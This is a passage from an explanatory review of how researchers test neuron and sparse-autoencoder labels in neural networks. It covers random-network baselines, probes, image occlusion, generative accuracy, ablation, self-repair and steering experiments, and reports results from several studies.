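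Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, one of the other three types, recovered 3 of the 3,200. SAEs can therefore find the true features, but they can also reconstruct the data well without finding them. They mostly missed the rare features, which are often the ones a safety researcher would want to label.

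A tie can also mean that the measure is too crude to detect a difference. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. Two of its measures failed several checks, and Chanin advises against using them. The others were noisier and worse at distinguishing between SAEs than researchers had assumed. Korznikov and colleagues took some of their measures from SAEBench. If those measures can't distinguish a good SAE from a mediocre one, they may also fail to distinguish a trained SAE from a partly random one.

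### What probes find in random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts the ways an explanation can fail into four kinds, and random baselines help with only some of them. Applied to neuron labels, they are:

- **Estimation error:** another sample of texts, or another random seed, would have produced a different label.
- **Misspecification:** even the best short phrase describes the unit badly.
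- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible labels fit the evidence equally well.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** the researcher measures one thing and reports another, for example by showing that a concept can be read from the activations and concluding that the network computes it.

Baselines mainly address the mismatch. They do little about non-identifiability, since two rival labels for a unit can both beat every random network.

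Three experiments in the paper show how much the choice of baseline matters. They use probes, which are simple models trained to predict a property of the input from a layer's activations. A probe starts from a concept and looks for it in the network, whereas labelling starts from a unit, but the same question arises about what training contributed. Each experiment compared the trained model with 100 randomized versions:

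| Property | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer much better | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech of each word | BERT | Large effects | Only the middle layers better, with much smaller effects |
| Latitude and longitude of a named place | Pythia-160m | Much better, even from the embeddings alone | The final layers better |

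BERT may have learned something about sentiment despite the sentiment result. A random network still carries information about which words are in a review, and words like "wonderful" and "boring" are enough for a fair guess. The trained model's advantage over the random ones also grew in the later layers. The test used 1,000 sentences, so a larger one might detect a contribution from training.

For parts of speech, the paper gives a similar explanation. Much of the information is already in the token embeddings and remains after they pass through random layers. "The" is an article in nearly every sentence, so a probe only has to recognize the word. The middle layers may do better because they use context, which a probe needs for a word like "run" that can be a noun or a verb. The paper recommends reporting the trained model's improvement over the random one, since its improvement over guessing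 also includes what a probe could get from the input alone.

Training had a clear effect in the geography experiment. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in the places' coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. In the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random baseline.

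However, the random networks in this experiment kept the trained embeddings. Freshly initialized embeddings contain no geography, so the 45% was a product of training. A tie between the trained and random layers would have shown that the layers added nothing to the embeddings, but the model as a whole would still have learned where places are. Heap and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by running their comparison both with and without the trained embeddings.

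### What a tie means for a label

The label on the "vegetables" latent is correct, even though the network's weights are random. The latent fires on that word, so a reader could use the label to predict its activations well. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE may faithfully capture something simple that a random network does, such as preserving the identity of its input tokens.

If labels are equally good for a baseline network with random weights, a good label is no longer evidence that the trained model learned the concept. People often assume it is, because a label like "vegetables" names a concept and they expect a model with a unit for a concept to have some grasp of it.

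How much this matters depends on what the label is for. Someone who wants to find texts that mention vegetables can use the latent from the random network, although a keyword search would be simpler. Someone who argues that a model represents deception because it has a latent labelled "deception" has a bigger problem, because a random network could also have a latent that activates on that word. A direct check is to test the latent on passages where someone deceives someone else but no related word appears. A single-token latent would not activate on them. This test also evaluates the particular latent in question, which a comparison of averages does not.

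Defenders of SAEs can reasonably object that an average over randomly chosen latents hides the interesting ones. Latents that respond to a single token are the easiest to label, so a network full of them will score well, and a trained network that has broader concepts in place of some of them may score worse. Heap and colleagues largely agree. They write that they don't claim SAEs capture no more from trained transformers than from random ones, and their entropy results suggest that SAEs do capture more, so the study casts more doubt on the scores than on the latents.

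The scores still affect which SAEs researchers build. If a laboratory compares designs by their average label score, it may favour the design with the most single-token latents, which are the least informative about what the model has learned. Comparing latents with similar entropy or reporting entropy next to the score would reduce this bias.

Even when a trained network's labels are better on average than those of every random network, many individual labels can be too broad or wrong, so beating the baseline doesn't verify any particular label.

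### Labels used as first guesses

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from these requirements because such work is meant to produce hypotheses, not test them. A few bad labels do little harm when a researcher browses labels for a unit that might respond to flattery and then tests the candidates on new texts. Requiring a baseline for every guess would also take a lot of computing time. Heap and colleagues needed about 70 hours on one graphics processor for each version of Pythia-6.9b, so 20 random versions would take 1,400 hours, or about 58 days. The same test would take about 20 hours for Pythia-160m.

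Exempting exploratory work from the baseline is reasonable, but people often keep using neuron labels after the exploration ends. Public collections store thousands of them, and a later user sees a short phrase with no sign that it began as a guess. Whether a label needs a baseline therefore depends on how someone uses it. A researcher who uses a stored label as evidence of what a model has learned needs one, even if the label came from exploratory work.

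Some researchers would rather judge explanations by their usefulness in practical tasks. The paper is sympathetic to this view but points out that a usefulness test also needs a baseline. If a monitor built on labelled latents catches 80% of harmful requests, it matters whether one built on latents from a random network would catch 75%.

Researchers who can't test 20 random networks can still learn something from one. With only one, the p-value can't fall below 0.5, so the comparison can't establish that training made a difference. But if the random network's labels score as high as the trained network's, the score alone can't support a claim about learning.

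## Testing whether the neuron does what its label implies

A label can predict when a unit fires on many kinds of text and still be a poor description of what the unit does. Researchers have to intervene to learn what it does. They can change the input and check whether the unit responds as the label predicts, or change the unit's activation and check whether the output shifts as the label implies. A label can pass one test and fail the other.

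### Covering part of an image

Someone who knows what makes a unit respond should be able to predict how covering part of an image will change the unit's activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), using units from InceptionV1, an image classifier. For each unit, they took an image that activates it strongly and made two copies, each with a plain square over a different part. They placed one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

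Most participants first saw nine reference images for the unit. Some saw the photographs that activate it most, which are the usual evidence for a label. Others saw synthetic images that an algorithm had adjusted to maximize the unit's activation. Many researchers expected synthetic images to work better, because a photograph of a dog's face can't show whether the unit responds to the whole face or only to the eyes.

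| Reference images | Online participants | The two lead authors |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 67% | 69% |
| Strongest photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Mixture of both | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the key patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The abstract gives 68% for synthetic images. Random guessing would give 50%. Every kind of reference helped a little, and the differences between them were not significant. People beat chance without references because the important part of a photograph is often easy to guess. A rule that always keeps the most prominent object visible scored 63%, so the references improved on that rule by only about four percentage points.

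Accuracy varied widely between units. A few were easy, such as one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but on most units people scored close to or just above chance. Some trials were hard because the two copies activated the unit almost equally. Nobody wrote labels in this experiment, so it tests only the evidence behind labels. The result is still discouraging, because after studying nine top examples, people often couldn't tell which part of another top example mattered.

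### Writing new inputs from the label

For language models, researchers can test the unit on new texts that another model writes from the label, as Huang and colleagues did for GPT-4's labels. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, use a similar measure called generative accuracy:

1. Give a language model only the label, and ask for ten sentences that should activate the latent strongly.
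2. Record the latent's highest activation in each sentence.
3. Count the share of sentences that exceed half of the highest activation stored for the latent on Neuronpedia.

They also use an easier input test. A model writes five sentences that should activate the latent and five that shouldn't, and the label passes if the average activation is higher for the first five. The table gives the range of results over six layers from three language models, with 300 latents per layer:

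| Source of the labels | Generative accuracy | Labels passing the input test |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default (GPT-4o-mini) | 16–38% | 38–70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19–56% | 42–86% |
| GPT-5 | 19–54% | 47–86% |
| SAEExplainer | 27–58% | 51–84% |

He and colleagues trained SAEExplainer, a language model, to write labels for latents, using the latent's activation on generated texts as the reward. In one example, GPT-5 had labelled a latent as third-person verbs ending in "-s", but a sentence containing "checks", "signs" and "sends" didn't activate it at all. SAEExplainer labelled it as film titles with the word "Hates", and a sentence listing invented titles of that kind activated it at 12.4, about four times its highest value on Neuronpedia.

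Generative accuracy is close to precision and doesn't measure recall, so a label that names one reliable trigger word can score well even if it misses most of what the latent responds to. Training on activations may encourage such labels. When He and colleagues let their system choose among more candidate labels, generative accuracy rose, but the labels described the latent's effect on output less well.

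A label that correctly describes what activates the latent moderately can also fail, because its sentences don't reach the threshold of half the maximum activation. The large gap between the two columns suggests that many labels are partly right but don't identify what activates the latent most strongly.

### How much of the effect comes from the top

Changing the unit itself shows which of its activations matter to the rest of the network. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each neuron in the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured how the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images. They then ranked the images by the neuron's original activation and added up the sizes of the changes:

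| Images included | Share of the neuron's total effect | Effect per image, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% | 8.6 times |
| Top 100 | 1.5% | 7.6 times |
| Top 2% | 10% | 5.1 times |
| Top 10% | 31% | 3.1 times |
| Top 50% | 77% | 1.5 times |

Each top-activating image matters much more than other images do, but there are so few of them that together they account for little of the total. MILAN generates its labels from the top 15 images and CLIP-Dissect mainly uses the top 100, so these labels are based on images that account for less than 2% of what the neuron does.

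A label based on top-activating examples can still be right if the neuron responds to the same thing at lower activations. One neuron in the study responded to different kinds of birds at different strengths, so "bird" would describe most of its range. Another responded most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals, so methods that used only the top images missed the animals.

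Oikarinen and Weng removed neurons by setting them to zero, which may make the effect look more evenly spread than it is. Zeroing a neuron also removes its usual background level, which later layers may depend on for every image. Setting the neuron to its average activation would avoid this. The percentages don't apply to SAE latents, which are already at zero on most inputs. Removing a latent can only matter on inputs where it fires, though weak activations could still contribute much of the effect.

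Oikarinen and Weng also tested labels directly by replacing a neuron's activations with the ones its label predicts:

score = 1 − (change in loss with predicted activations) / (change in loss with the neuron fixed at its average).

A perfect label scores 1, and a label no better than the average scores 0. CLIP-Dissect's labels averaged 0.02, and the best version of Linear Explanations reached 0.07. Part of the shortfall may come from the model that turned labels into predicted activations, and some neurons may have no short description. But replacing these neurons with their labels would still lose nearly all of the information they pass on.

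### Labels for inputs and labels for outputs

A label is often meant to indicate what the model will write if someone amplifies the unit. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tests this by amplifying a unit while the model continues a prompt such as "I think", then doing the same with two random units. A judge model picks which of the three sets of texts best fits the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

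For one group of SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B, the judge chose correctly for 49% of labels written from top examples and 57% of labels written from the words the latent directly promotes. On the input test, labels from top examples usually did better. Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests.

Labels written from inputs still carry some information about outputs. In He and colleagues' study, Neuronpedia's default labels scored between 57% and 69% on the output test in five of the six layers. In the sixth they scored 33%, no better than guessing.

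A latent's input and output descriptions can differ without either being wrong. For example, one latent activates on sentences about business competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, the descriptions suggest trade wars and bidding wars. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output labels of 100 latents, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41% of the latents, described complementary aspects for 23%, and had no clear relation for 13%. For the remaining 23%, the output label was more general.

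Some latents are easy to describe only by their inputs or only by their effect on the output. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) reports one that makes the model write words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a latent that responds clearly to words like "primary". When it was amplified strongly, the model repeated "school", as if completing "primary school". A label based on the top examples would describe the input accurately but name the wrong word for the output.

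The strength of the change also affects the result. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a latent in Gemma-2-2B whose label describes an AI disclaiming human feelings. Pushing the model moderately against the latent's direction reduced such disclaimers from 97% of answers to 61%, as the label implies. But it also raised the share of answers that spoke as "we" from 6% to 100%, which the label gives no reason to expect. The text remained fluent, so the switch to "we" wasn't a sign of the model breaking down. They screened 50 latents in another model and found no other clear case, though steering often damaged that model's text too much for the screen to detect one.

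Almost any large change to a model's activations will affect its output, so researchers need to compare the effect of changing the labelled unit with the effect of changing others. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), changing selected latents moved a model's preference between answers to multiple-choice questions by 0.187 on average. Changing random active latents moved it by 0.146, so most of the effect didn't depend on which active latents were changed.

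### Activation scores compared with interventions

Researchers often look for latents to edit by ranking them on how closely their activations follow some behaviour. Guo and colleagues prove that, in general, such a ranking can't show what an edit will do. Suppose two units always have the same activation on ordinary text, but the output depends only on the second. The first unit predicts the output perfectly, yet changing it doesn't affect the output. Ordinary text can't reveal this because the two units never differ on it.

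The missing information is in the model's weights. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as each activation changes, so for a small edit,

predicted effect = average over prompts of (edit to the activations) · (gradient of the output).

Guo and colleagues compared this prediction with one from a linear probe, which fits a line relating a latent's activation on the last token to the output. They used four language models and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and doing simple arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and 1,755 others to test them.

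For latents picked by one discovery method, the effect given by the gradient was typically only 3% to 5% of the probe's slope, so the probe greatly overestimated what an edit would do. Guo and colleagues also set single latents to zero. In cases where this had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more likely or less likely 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe.

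The probe's result looks worse than chance because a prediction of no change counts as wrong. Many latents fire only at earlier positions in the prompt, which the probe doesn't read, so it predicts that removing them will have no effect. Probes that average over the whole prompt avoided most of this problem but still overestimated the effects overall.

The difference affects which latents a researcher would choose. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that the discovery method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but in the broader comparison on new prompts, sets of latents chosen by gradient also had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation in every model and task.

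Gradients are reliable only for modest changes in activation. When the researchers amplified latents to five times their highest observed activation, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half for most of them. A gradient would therefore poorly predict the effects of a change as extreme as the one in Golden Gate Claude.

The study didn't test written labels, but detection, fuzzing and simulation scores also use only activations on ordinary text. A high score on any of them therefore can't show what a latent does to the output.

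### Why removing a unit may change nothing

A unit can matter even if removing it has no effect, because other parts of the network may make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers from a language model and found that another layer often compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, point out that this compensation, known as self-repair, leaves a component's true effect unclear. A component that contributes a great deal but has a perfect backup could count as either important or irrelevant.

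They also argue that removal experiments can still identify the most important components, because self-repair is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest. The results are least reliable for components of middling importance.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent repair isn't a response to damage at all. They studied how four language models judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. The researchers gradually weakened and then reversed these neurons' signal and measured what 81 later components contributed:

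contribution = a + γλ,

where a and γ are constants for each component, and λ is 1 in the unmodified model, 0 with the signal removed and −1 with it reversed. For 68 of the 81 components, γ was reliably different from zero. In 52 of these it was negative, meaning that the component opposes the signal even when nobody has interfered.

Suppose a neuron adds 3 points to the score of the right answer, and a later component reacts to it by subtracting 1. Removing the neuron removes both effects, so the score falls by only 2, as if something had repaired a third of the damage. If the later component subtracted 3, removing the neuron would change nothing. The neuron's net effect would then be zero in the normal model too, unlike that of a neuron with a backup that switches on only after damage. Removing the neuron isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but trying several values of λ is. Ahmad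 and colleagues chose components connected with words for truth and falsity, so this kind of opposition may be less common elsewhere.

Several units can also share a function. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three latents in Qwen3-1.7B that they could suppress one at a time without spoiling the model's recipes or instructions for changing a tyre. When they suppressed all three together at the same strength, the sentences kept their structure but were sometimes filled with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they changed the activations by a similar amount in random directions. It happened in none of the 360 outputs they produced by suppressing five other sets of three latents.

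*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a way to find backups by removing one set of components and measuring which of the remaining ones become more important. A negative result is more informative after this kind of search. The result also depends on the prompts and on what the researcher measures, since removing a unit that affects punctuation won't change the answers to a quiz.

### When a descriptive label is enough

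Someone who only reads a unit's activation, for example to search a collection for texts about a subject or to raise an alarm when the subject comes up, doesn't need to know how the unit affects the model's output. They need it to detect the subject with good precision and recall. A unit can do this without affecting the output, and removing it from the model wouldn't help measure either.

Anyone who plans to change a unit, or uses its label to explain the model's behaviour, needs to test it with an intervention. An engineer who wants to suppress a "flattery" latent should test the suppression at the intended strength, on the kind of conversation where it will be used, and look for side effects. A researcher who claims that a model refused a request because a "danger" latent fired needs to change that latent in the same situation and see whether the refusal changes. *Sparse Autoencoders for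 Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) sets a similar standard, but notes that even a well-controlled effect supports only a claim about the edit. Explaining how the unmodified model reached its answer takes further evidence.

Recording separate labels for inputs and outputs would prevent some of the confusion. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups of neurons, with one description of the words that drive a group and another of the words it makes more or less likely. On questions about state capitals, the automatic descriptions of output effects had an average correlation of 0.81 with the measured effects, compared with 0.65 for descriptions written by people. The automatic system had an advantage in this comparison because it writes several descriptions and keeps the one that scores best.
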